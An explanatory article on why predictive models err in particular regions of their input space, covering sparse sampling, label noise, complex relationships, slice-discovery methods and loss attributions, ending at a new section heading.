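# Using explanations to find out why a model is inaccurate in part of its input space: sparse sampling, label noise and complex relationships

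## Why a model can be inaccurate in one part of its input space

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that estimates an outcome for a new case from its features. For a house, the features might be floor area, age and location, and the outcome might be the sale price. People usually judge such a model by its average error on test cases that were not used to fit it, but this average can hide much larger errors for some kinds of case. A price model that is off by 5 per cent on average across a city may be off by 30 per cent for the farmhouses on its edge.

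Those farmhouses occupy a region, which is a part of the input space (the space of all possible descriptions). A region consists of the inputs that satisfy a rule on the features, such as "built before 1900 and outside the ring road", or that lie close to a particular point. The literature on finding weak spots usually calls the data points in a region a slice.

Sparse sampling, label noise and complex relationships are common causes of a model's inaccuracy in one region of its input space. Sparse sampling means that the training data contain too few points in the region to determine the model's predictions there, for example because only three farmhouses were sold in ten years. Label noise means that the recorded outcomes differ from the true ones because of measurement error or mistaken annotation, as when sellers in one district misreport what they received. A relationship is complex when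 the outcome depends on the features in a way that requires a more flexible model, or many more examples, than the rest of the input space does. In the suburbs, price may rise roughly in line with floor area, while in the old town the price of a fourth-floor flat depends on the combination of lift, street and view.

An omitted variable can have the same effect on the data as label noise. It is an unrecorded quantity that affects the outcome, so identical recorded inputs can have different outcomes. For example, two houses may match on every recorded feature but sell for very different prices because one has a rotten roof. Both prices are correct, but the data look the same as they would if the prices were unreliable. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of two classes that overlap on a single feature but separate cleanly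 when a second feature is added. Lowering an image's resolution can also remove information needed to determine the label. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photo of a ship for which several labels become plausible after it is shrunk to a thumbnail.

### Noise, bias and variance at a point

Statisticians have a standard way of dividing up a model's error. Fix one input *x*. Draw a training set, fit the model, record its prediction for *x*, and repeat with many fresh training sets of the same size. The predictions *ŷ* will scatter around some mean. The outcomes *y* at that input scatter too, around their own mean. The expected squared error is then a sum of three terms:

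$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y]-\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Noise is the error that remains for the best possible predictor on the given features. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that this term does not depend on the model. Squared bias measures how far the model's typical prediction is systematically from the right one. Variance measures how much the model's predictions change across training sets. Averaging each term over the points in a region gives the noise, squared bias and variance for that region, but these are hard to estimate for real groups because the true mean outcome is unknown.

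Variance is the least intuitive of the three, because a practitioner normally fits one model and doesn't see the models that other samples of the data would have produced. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted 100 logistic regressions, a simple kind of classifier, to different resamples of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. All 100 models made the same prediction for one person in the test set. For another, about half predicted reoffending and half did not, so the prediction depended on the resample. With random forests, a more flexible method, the probability that two models would agree was below 0.7 for about half of the test cases. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, the rate expected from random guessing.

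The causes correspond roughly to bias, variance and noise. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) examines why models serve some groups of people worse than others. It attributes a difference in bias to a model class that is not flexible enough for both groups, a difference in variance to sample size or the spread of the features, and a difference in noise to unmeasured variables. It suggests changing the model to address bias, adding training samples to address variance, and measuring more variables to address noise.

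Sparse sampling raises variance, as a simple example shows. Suppose the model predicts for a region by averaging the *n* outcomes recorded there, each with variance *σ²*. The variance of that prediction is *σ²/n*, which is large when there are few points and halves when the data doubles. Noisier outcomes increase *σ²*, so they raise this variance as well as the noise, because the model partly fits errors in the records. A complex relationship raises the bias of a rigid model. A flexible model can fit the relationship, but its variance is higher because it has to estimate more detail from the same number of points.

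The mapping is therefore not one to one, and two things complicate it further. Where data are sparse, many models rely on data from neighbouring regions, which causes bias if the relationship there is different. Omitted variables also add to the noise, although their effect is structure that the recorded features cannot express. Gruber and colleagues show that the noise at *x* equals the average noise that would remain if the missing variable *z* were recorded, plus the average squared error from ignoring *z*. For example, if houses sell for 200 or 300 (thousand) depending only on the roof, and both prices are equally common, then without the roof in the data the best guess is 250 and the noise is 50², or 2,500. Recording the roof reduces the noise to zero.

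The way data are collected can even reduce the measured noise term to zero. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) observe in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that most image datasets keep only one label per picture, so no disagreement between labels can be measured. They also observe that a large network trained to convergence has almost no error left on its training set. They conclude that variance dominates in such models, whereas noise and bias dominate in simple ones. If so, any harm from mislabelled pictures in a large vision model will be counted as variance, along with the effects of sparse sampling.

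### The same error in three regions

An example with invented figures shows why the choice of repair matters. Three regions have the same expected squared error, 0.30. Region S is sparsely sampled, region N has noisy outcomes, and region C has a complex relationship that the current model is too inflexible to fit. Suppose that doubling the data in a region halves its variance and changes nothing else, and that a more flexible model doubles the variance everywhere, cuts the squared bias of C to 0.02, and leaves the small biases of S and N unchanged.

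| Region | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Error now | Error with local data doubled | Error with a more flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (sparse sampling) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| N (noisy outcomes) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| C (complex relationship) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

More data greatly reduces the error in region S but barely helps in C or N. The flexible model more than halves the error in C, but nearly doubles it in S and slightly increases it in N. Reducing the error in N takes better records or an extra feature. If rechecking the prices halved the noise in N, its error would drop to 0.175 even if its variance didn't fall. Someone who saw only the column of 0.30s would have no reason to prefer one repair to another, and could easily pick one that increases the error.

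### When predictions are simply right or wrong

Squared error suits numerical outcomes, but many models pick a class, and the pick is right or wrong. The error then no longer splits into the same simple sum, and statisticians have never agreed on a replacement. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* notes that the various attempts have produced significantly different definitions. Chen and colleagues, and later Zietlow and colleagues, adopted the version from Domingos (2000), *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*. Domingos gives the proofs in a longer article, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*.

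Domingos starts from two reference points at each input. The optimal prediction is the most probable class. The main prediction is the class that the models choose most often across training sets. Bias is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if they differ. Variance is the share of models that depart from the main prediction, and noise is the chance that the outcome departs from the optimal one. With two classes, the expected error is

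$$\text{error} = (2q-1)\cdot\text{noise} + \text{bias} \pm \text{variance}$$

where *q* is the share of models that make the optimal prediction. The sign before the variance is plus where the main prediction is optimal and minus where it is not.

The minus sign means that variance reduces the error when the models' most common prediction is wrong, because the models that differ from it choose the correct class. For an input without noise, if 60 per cent of models choose the right class, the bias is 0, the variance is 0.4 and the error is 0.4. If only 40 per cent do, the bias is 1, the variance is again 0.4 and the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Noise also increases the error in the first case and reduces it in the second. With noise of 0.1, the two errors become 0.42 and 0.58.

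Adding data can therefore make a model less accurate in a region where its usual prediction is wrong. If the extra data only make its predictions more consistent, it will be wrong more often. The error rate falls only if the data also change the usual prediction. Domingos adds that variance helps less in such regions when there are more than two classes, because a prediction that differs from the usual wrong one may also be wrong.

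### Wrong labels in the training data and in the test data

"Noisy labels" can mean errors in the training labels, which make the model less accurate, or errors in the test labels, which only make an accurate model look inaccurate.

Gruber and colleagues analyse errors in training labels for a yes-or-no outcome. A model trained on faulty labels converges on the true probability of "yes", plus the probability of a false "yes", minus the probability of a false "no". Unless the two kinds of mistake exactly cancel at every input, the model is biased, however flexible it is, and more data from the same source will not remove the bias. This happens even when the mistakes are purely random. If the true probability is 0.9 and annotators flip one label in five regardless of its value, the recorded probability of "yes" is 0.74. A classifier that only has to choose the more likely answer will still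 be right in this case, but it can be wrong when one kind of mistake is more common than the other. If the true probability in a region is 0.7 and annotators miss 40 per cent of the positive cases, the recorded probability is 0.42, and the classifier learns the wrong answer for the whole region.

Suppose the training labels are clean but a share *r* of the test labels has been flipped at random. A classifier with true error rate *e* will then appear to have an error rate of *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*). With a true rate of 5 per cent and one test label in ten flipped, the apparent rate is 14 per cent. Most of the measured error then comes from the flipped test labels, and retraining would be wasted effort. If outcomes are numerical and scored by squared error, independent mean-zero errors in the test values add their variance to every model's score.

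The worst case is when the same faulty process produces both the training and test data. If every seller in a district reports a fifth less than the true price, a model can learn the false prices perfectly and be tested against equally false ones. The measured error is then small, so the region attracts no attention. Only an independent check of some outcomes, such as a comparison with bank transfers, would expose the problem.

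### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are used alongside noise, bias and variance. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome given the inputs, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the true relationship. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

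Gruber and colleagues classify noise as aleatoric uncertainty and both variance and bias as epistemic uncertainty, since variance arises from finite data and bias from a model with the wrong form. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) interprets noise and variance the same way for a predicted probability, where the noise for an event of probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Under this interpretation, sparse sampling is an epistemic problem and label noise is mainly an aleatoric one. A tutorial for engineers, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), adds that random measurement error in a region increases aleatoric uncertainty there, while systematic error increases epistemic uncertainty.

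The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less clear when the relationship is complex. Analysts often fit an ensemble of models, then treat the disagreement among them as epistemic uncertainty and the uncertainty each one predicts as aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating the two together, warns that if all the models are too simple, their misfit will be counted as aleatoric. For example, straight lines fitted to a curve can agree closely with one another while each predicts a wide scatter. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes two schools that disagree about whether this is a mistake. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains within the chosen class of models, and the other as only what no model could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman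 suggest that the form of the model is practically no longer a concern with very flexible learners. Gruber and colleagues reply that this holds only if all relevant features are available and measured without error, which is not the case in many applications.

Aleatoric uncertainty can sometimes be reduced, and more data do not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although many authors define the two as if neither were true. Recording the roof removes noise that further sales would not remove, however many were added. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can find structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. According to the practical rule in the *JUCAL* paper, adding rows to a table reduces epistemic uncertainty, mainly in the region where the rows are added, while adding columns reduces aleatoric uncertainty and typically increases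 epistemic uncertainty, because there is more to learn. Less noise reduces both. In the paper's experiments on six text datasets, larger training sets lowered the estimated epistemic uncertainty on all six with the larger of two ensembles and on five with the smaller, while the aleatoric estimate rose on average. The paper calls these estimates noisy and the experiments too limited.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that whether more data reduce uncertainty can depend entirely on where they come from. Young's example has two regions and one hidden fact, which is equally likely to be true or false. Labels in the first region are coin flips unrelated to the fact, while labels in the second reveal it exactly. A million training points from the first region therefore leave the uncertainty in the second unchanged, but a single label from the second removes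 it. In a milder version, a small share of the draws fall in the second region. Drawing *n* points then achieves essentially nothing until *n* approaches one over that share, which means on the order of 10,000 draws for a region that receives one in 10,000. Fixing sparse sampling requires data from the region itself, and enlarging the dataset without changing its composition adds them very slowly.

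### Four kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is a human-readable account of a model's behaviour or error. Four kinds can help diagnose a weak region. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to some quantity, such as the prediction, the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) or the uncertainty. A rule describes the region in terms of the features, like the one about old houses outside the ring road. Training examples can also be explanations. If the most similar house in the data stood 40 kilometres away and sold in 1998, that helps explain why the prediction failed. The fourth kind splits the region's error into noise, squared bias and variance.

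The best-known feature attributions are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Suppose a model predicts an average house price of 200 (thousand) with no information about a house, 240 with only the floor area, 230 with only the location, and 300 with both. If the area is revealed first, it contributes 40 and the location contributes 60. If the location is revealed first, it contributes 30 and the area contributes 70. The averages are 55 for area and 45 for location, which add up to the difference of 100 between the final prediction and the starting point. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually samples them or exploits the structure of the model.

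The same procedure works on the error. If the house sold for 240, the absolute error is 40 with no information, 0 with the area alone, 10 with the location alone and 60 with both. Averaging over the two orders gives contributions of 5 for area and 15 for location. Location therefore added more to the error, even though area raised the prediction more.

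## Finding the region and describing it

Before asking why a model fails in a region, an analyst has to find the region and state which cases belong to it. For tabular data, the description can be a rule on the features. Images and texts have no named columns, so the usual approach is to group similar cases first and then describe the groups in words. Either way, the search should use cases the model was not fitted on, because a flexible model may make almost no errors on its training data.

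### Searching for rules in a table

Slice Finder, a program presented by Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, shows the basic steps. It cuts numerical features into ranges, so that every condition has the form "age = 20–30" or "sex = male". It then tries all single conditions, followed by combinations of two, three and so on. For each candidate slice *S*, it compares the average loss *ψ* with the average loss in the rest of the data, *S′*, and divides the difference by the spread of the individual losses:

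$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

A *φ* of 1 means that the two sets of losses are one standard deviation apart. A slice qualifies if *φ* exceeds a threshold set by the user and the difference is statistically significant. The program doesn't add further conditions to a slice that already qualifies, since the result would be smaller and harder to read. It lists slices with fewer conditions first, and larger slices before smaller ones.

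Chung and colleagues give an example of a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.35 overall, but 0.44 for the 5,000 people with a bachelor's degree, 0.49 for the 1,600 with a master's and 0.56 for the 400 with a doctorate.

A decision tree trained to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions also produces rules, often faster than a search through all combinations. But a tree puts each case in exactly one leaf, so it can identify at most one of two overlapping weak regions. When Chung and colleagues planted weak slices in artificial data, the search recovered them more accurately than the tree did.

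### A worked case from materials science

Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, searched for the regions where a model works well, so the weak region is what remains. Their models predicted the formation energy, a measure of stability, of aluminium, gallium and indium oxides that might serve as transparent conductors. They used 2,400 materials for training and 600 for testing.

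Three of the models used the same regression method but encoded the crystals differently. MBTR records which elements are present and the distances between pairs of atoms. SOAP describes the density of atoms within a fixed radius of each atom, and *n*-gram counts chains of bonded atoms. The three models' mean errors were almost identical, at 14.2, 14.1 and 14.7 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per cation, or metal atom.

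Each candidate rule joined several thresholds with "and". Sutton and colleagues scored a rule *σ* by its impact:

$$\text{impact}(\sigma)=\underbrace{\frac{s}{k}}_{\text{coverage}}\times\underbrace{\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} l_i-\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in\sigma} l_i\Big)}_{\text{fall in error}}$$

*k* is the number of test points used in the search, *s* is the number that satisfy the rule, and *lᵢ* is the model's error on point *i*, relative to the true value. Multiplying the two factors keeps a tiny but extreme region from scoring highest. A rule that covers 40 per cent of the points and lowers the average error by 5 units scores 2.0, while one that covers 2 per cent and lowers it by 30 units scores only 0.6. Reversing the sign of the second factor makes the search look for weak regions directly.

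The encodings have hundreds of dimensions, so rules written in them would mean little to a chemist. The search used simpler features, such as bond lengths and the shape of the unit cell (the repeating block of the crystal). In the table, *a*, *b* and *c* are the cell's edge lengths from longest to shortest, *β* is the angle between *a* and *c*, and *γ* is the angle between *a* and *b*. The last column uses a limit of 24.9 meV per cation, half the average energy gap between the most stable structure and the next most stable. A larger error can make the model pick the wrong structure.

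| Model | Rule for the reliable region | Test points covered | Mean error, overall and inside | Errors above the limit, overall and inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | at least 50 atoms per cell, *γ* ≤ 98.83°, mean Al–O distance ≤ 2.06 Å | 44% | 14.2, 7.6 | 12.8%, 1.7% |
| SOAP | *a/c* ≤ 3.87, *γ* < 90.35°, *β* ≥ 88.68° | 78% | 14.1, 11.7 | 13.3%, 9.0% |
| *n*-gram | *b* ≥ 5.59 Å, *γ* < 90.35°, mean Al–O distance ≤ 2.06 Å, mean Ga–O distance ≤ 2.07 Å | 52% | 14.7, 10.2 | 16.2%, 10.8% |

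The MBTR model is therefore accurate enough for screening inside its region. The same figures imply that more than 20 per cent of its errors outside the region exceed the limit.

The errors reported inside the regions were measured on held-out data. Sutton and colleagues searched for a rule on 500 test points and measured the error on the other 100, repeating this six times and holding out a different 100 each time. The MBTR model's mean error inside its region was 7.6 on both the search points and the held-out points. The search selected the same rule in four of the six rounds for MBTR and SOAP, and in five for *n*-gram.

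The same search on a much cruder model, which used only averaged properties of the atoms, found a best region with a mean error of 60.2, compared with 65.5 overall, so the method does not find a reliable region for every model. A region may also have a lower error only because its outcomes vary less. In all three regions, however, the error fell by more than the spread of the outcomes did, though only slightly more for SOAP.

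### Plotting error against one feature

An error dependence plot shows how the error changes on either side of a rule's threshold, which the rule itself doesn't show. Each plot covers one feature. In *Beyond Average Performance*, Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa (2021) obtain the errors by cross-validation, predicting each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts. They then divide the feature's values into bins and plot the errors in each bin beside those for the whole dataset.

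Their example is a simple classifier that labels 675 breast tumours as benign or malignant and gets 16 wrong. One feature, "normal nucleoli", runs from 1 to 10. For values from 5 to 7, the model misclassified 6 of 57 tumours, or about 11 per cent. At a value of 1, it misclassified 4 of 426, but three of those were malignant tumours that it labelled benign. It made no such mistake at any other value. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that the most dangerous errors may occur where the error rate is low.

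Plots of single features can miss a weak region that depends on a combination of features. *Subgroup mining for performance analysis of regression models*, by Pimentel, Azevedo and Torgo, gives an example from a dataset of 198 cases with chemical measurements. When ammonium, phosphate and oxygen were plotted separately, the errors looked ordinary in one range of each. But for cases in all three ranges, the lower quartile of the errors was above the median for the whole dataset.

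Searching over rules can find such combinations, but there are many rules to try. Eight numerical features with five bins each allow 7,000 rules with exactly three conditions. Pimentel and colleagues required a rule to cover at least 5 per cent of the cases, which is only ten cases in this dataset.

### Slices in images and text

For images and text, most methods start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar lists. Domino, introduced by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set the pattern for much later work. It embeds the test images with a network trained on pictures and captions together, so that pictures and phrases share one space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters, by maximising

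$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{w}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{w}$$

where *zᵢ* is the embedding of image *i*, *yᵢ* its label and *ŷᵢ* the model's prediction. The first two factors gather images that look alike. The last two gather images with the same kind of error, and the weight *w* sets how much that counts. To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and returns the phrase that lies closest to what remains.

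Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew the weak slice, using photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made some slices rare in the training data and gave others wrong labels. In the rest, the class was correlated with another attribute, so the model could learn a shortcut. Domino identified 36 per cent of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23 per cent. On photos, the phrase that Domino ranked first, out of thousands, was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of settings, depending on the type of slice.

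Newer methods find more of the planted slices. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to its nearest neighbours and search for a size-limited set of images with high loss and many links between them. They compared methods by taking the ten most typical members of each discovered slice and measuring the share that belonged to the planted slice. Their method scored 61 per cent on rare slices (Domino scored 53), 61 per cent on slices with noisy labels (Domino 52) and 47 per cent on correlation slices (Domino 36).

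This method needs only the loss on each case, so it also works for tasks other than classification. For a system that detects pedestrians and traffic lights, it returned scenes at night. For a classifier of toxic comments, it found a set of toxic comments that the model recognised only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for toxic comments in general. Most comments in this set were positive about minority groups.

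Such a search can find weak subgroups in medical images that splitting patients by their records would miss. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, using a version of Domino that doesn't need the true labels. They fitted 15 clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another set of about 22,000. The search consistently found subgroups with accuracy under 60 per cent, while most had about 90 per cent. Splitting the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group that weak, and the discovered subgroups did not correspond to those attributes.

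In skin-lesion images, the same method found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was only 5 per cent accurate. This low accuracy may be partly due to the method itself, because the clustering gives the model's predictions a large weight and so can group images the model classified as malignant. Where malignant lesions are rare, most of those predictions will be wrong, whatever else the images have in common.

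Some recent methods start with the description. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". A second model scores how well each object in the test images fits the condition. The system keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. On a benchmark of weak slices defined by experts, 73 per cent of the top ten members were correct, compared with 63 per cent for the best earlier method. But the benchmark is easier than a real search, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions outside those slices with the correct answers.

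A person can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies toxicity classifiers, a human labeller checks whether selected texts belong to a suspected slice. Other methods group errors by the training examples that influenced them.

### The worst-looking region is partly bad luck

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10 per cent everywhere, and an analyst divides 5,000 test cases into 100 regions of 50. At least one region will show 11 or more errors, a rate of at least 22 per cent, with a probability of 61 per cent by chance alone. On fresh cases from that region, the error rate would be about 10 per cent. Error rates also tend to be overestimated for selected regions that really are weak, because an analyst looking for high error rates is more likely to pick regions where chance has raised them.

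Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain that the usual measures of uncertainty are invalid for a candidate chosen because it scored best, and offer a correction. Medical trials have the same problem when researchers select the patients for whom a drug seemed to work unusually well or badly. According to *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), a confidence interval calculated without accounting for the search will contain the true effect less often than it should.

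Picking out the regions with the highest measured error rates can also distort the diagnosis. Error rates fluctuate most in regions with few test points, so these regions are overrepresented among the worst-looking ones. If the training and test data come from the same source, these regions also have few training points. An analyst who looks only at the worst-looking regions may therefore blame sparse sampling for high error rates that are partly due to chance.

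Testing more regions for significance raises the chance of a false alarm. With eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one is already 34 per cent. Slice Finder therefore uses an error budget that each test reduces and each discovery increases. This keeps the expected number of false alarms below a chosen share of all discoveries.

*Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) added meaningless random features to five real datasets. Standard methods of searching for groups where a model is inaccurate used these features in their rules, and did so more often as more were added. The paper's own method has a language model propose a short list of plausible groups and tests only those. On unseen prostate cancer data, accuracy in its top group differed by 37 percentage points from accuracy in the remaining patients. The difference was 26 points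 for the best standard method and 1 point for Slice Finder, perhaps partly because Slice Finder puts large slices first.

They also degraded a model's predictions for one of five groups in simulated data. Their method found the group every time, while the standard methods missed it in 5 to 75 per cent of runs. But the simulated features were gender, race, age, income and education, which a language model would probably suggest anyway. A weak region that nobody would expect is harder for such a method to find.

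The simplest safeguard, which Sutton and colleagues used, is to measure the error on data that played no part in the search. If there are too few cases to set some aside, an analyst can use bounds that hold for all candidate regions at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) constructs such bounds for how often a model's prediction intervals contain the true outcome, and the bounds remain valid for groups chosen after looking at the data. One of its examples covers 1,275 overlapping groups.

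### What a description leaves open

Fresh data can confirm that a region is weak, but the region may still contain errors with different causes. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the outcome is *x₁³ − x₁* plus noise that grows rapidly with a second feature, *x₂*. They fitted three models and searched for the reliable region of each:

- A linear model is reliable only for *x₁* between −0.3 and 0.3, because it cannot follow the curve elsewhere.
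- A flexible model that relies on nearby training points is reliable for *x₁* between −3.3 and 3.1 and *x₂* up to 0.1.
- A cubic model is reliable for *x₂* between −3.5 and 0.1, at any value of *x₁*.

The weak region of the flexible model mixes two problems. At high *x₂* the outcomes are noisy, while at extreme *x₁* the curve is too steep for the few training points there. The cubic model's rule separates these problems because it keeps the upper limit on *x₂* but has no limit on *x₁*. The cubic model also has a weak region at very low *x₂*, where the data contain almost no noise. The errors there arise because noisy points outside this region distort the whole fitted curve.

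Two searches of the same errors can also suggest different causes. Yu and colleagues examined a blond-hair detector using only photos labelled "not blond". Domino returned women with brown or blond hair, which suggests that some labels are wrong. Their own method returned women in photos with a twentieth-century look, which suggests that the model handles an unusual style badly.

Descriptions produced by a separate language or image model can also be wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Domino's keywords for one slice of photos of women included "man". Its method avoids this by using a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "blond hair", then chooses the class from those concepts alone. The method groups errors by the concepts that matter most to the prediction. In tests with known weak slices on four datasets, 83 to 100 per cent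 of the ten most typical members of the groups it found belonged to the known slice, against 41 to 86 per cent for Domino.

This design gives a partial clue to the cause. If the classifier gets the important concepts right but the class wrong, it has usually seen too few examples of that combination of concepts. In one test, a classifier had to add two handwritten digits, and 90 per cent of the images showing two ones were red. In those that were not red, it read both digits correctly but got the sum wrong. If the classifier gets a concept wrong, such as reading a 3 as a 2, the cause remains unknown. The method also needs training data with concept labels and works only for classifiers built in this way.

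An ordinary rule gives even less information about why the model is inaccurate. Chung and colleagues created their weak slices by flipping labels at random, so label noise caused all of them, but the form of the resulting rules doesn't indicate this. In their census example, the loss rises as the groups become smaller, from bachelor's degrees to doctorates. Sparse sampling would produce that pattern, but so would misreported incomes or an unrecorded difference between professions that matters more for people with advanced degrees. A rule does provide cases to inspect and features to investigate, although people may not draw the right conclusions from it.

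Sutton and colleagues also tested a possible cause. The rule for SOAP excluded crystals with long, narrow unit cells, and they suspected this was because the encoding's radius of 10 Å is shorter than the longest cells. They raised the radius to 20 Å and then to 30 Å, longer than any cell in the data, repeating the search each time. The condition on the cell's proportions was almost unchanged at 20 Å but disappeared at 30 Å, which is good evidence that the short radius had caused the errors in those crystals. The condition on the angle *γ*, which excludes about 18 per cent of the materials, remained at every radius. The rule doesn't show whether the excluded angles are too rare in the training data or too hard for the model to represent.

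## The view that feature attributions can show the cause

A rule shows where a model is inaccurate, but usually not why. Supporters of feature attributions argue that these can often supply the reason, because each cause should leave its own pattern across the features:

- Where data are sparse, the features behind the error should have values that were rare in the training data.
- Where outcomes are noisy, some features should affect how widely the outcomes scatter.
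- Where the relationship is complex, the effect of a feature should change within the region, because it depends on other features.

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* that attributions can also guide data collection and model design by showing which features drive a model's uncertainty. An attribution explains a single case, so it can help before anyone has found a weak region.

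### Attributing the prediction, the loss or the uncertainty

With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

*D* is the set of all features, and *S* is any subset of *D* that leaves out *j*. The payoff *v(S)* is the value of some quantity when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*.

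The choice of payoff determines what the attribution explains. For the prediction, *v(S)* is the model's average prediction given the features in *S*. For the loss, a common payoff is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. For the uncertainty, Watson and colleagues use the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over all possible outcomes. Entropy is the expected loss if the model's probabilities are right, so calculating it doesn't require the true outcome. In their experiments, they average the entropy of the model's full predictions over the unknown features, which is simpler but not equivalent.

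An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A model predicts whether a house will sell within a month. It gives a sale a probability of 0.5 with no information, 0.9 with floor area alone, 0.25 with location alone and 0.75 with both. The house does not sell.

| Quantity | With no information | With both features | Contribution of area | Contribution of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
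| Probability of a sale | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.45 | −0.20 |
| Loss (bits) | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.95 | −0.95 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.81 | −0.27 | +0.08 |

Area increased both the model's certainty and its error. If the house had sold, area would have reduced the loss, but the other two rows would be the same.

Most software attributes the prediction, which often gives little information about errors. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, found this with a model predicting monthly sales for stores of the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize. They used LIME, which approximates a model around one case with a simple linear model, to find the five most important features for each prediction. LIME ranked much the same features highest whether or not the error was large, so the model apparently relied on them in both cases. The figure for advertising costs, for example, was 18.8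 per cent among large errors and 18.7 per cent among reasonable predictions.

### Loss attributions on a mortality model

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, attributed the loss of a model that predicts mortality from NHANES, a US health survey. They trained the model on data from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014, where its AUROC was 0.868. This means it ranked a random person who died above a random survivor 86.8 per cent of the time.

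The loss was still much higher on the test data than on the training data. Attributions of the prediction to blood lead looked similar in both periods, but attributions of the loss to blood lead were much higher in the later one. To check this, the researchers hid the blood lead values of the ten highest-ranked people in each period. This affected the model's performance more on the test data, so they concluded that blood lead helps explain the gap in loss.

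The result identifies a feature to investigate, but several causes remain possible. Lead levels may have moved into a range that the training data barely covered, laboratories may have measured them differently, or the link between lead and mortality may have changed. Ten people per period is also a small sample, especially since the selection favours extreme cases.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee also created a fault by converting body weights from kilograms to pounds in the data from 2011 to 2014. The loss attributions for weight revealed the fault among people who died but not among survivors, because the model treated a higher weight as protective and the inflated weights made its correct predictions for survivors more confident. A fault can therefore stay hidden where it improves the predictions.

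The comparison group affects the result too. In another of their mortality models, age and sex dominated the explanation for a 74-year-old man when they compared him with the general population. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer contributed and physical activity mattered much more. Comparing cases in a weak region with the whole dataset can show what sets the region apart, while comparing them with one another can show what separates its bad predictions from its good ones.

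### Unusual values as a sign of sparse sampling

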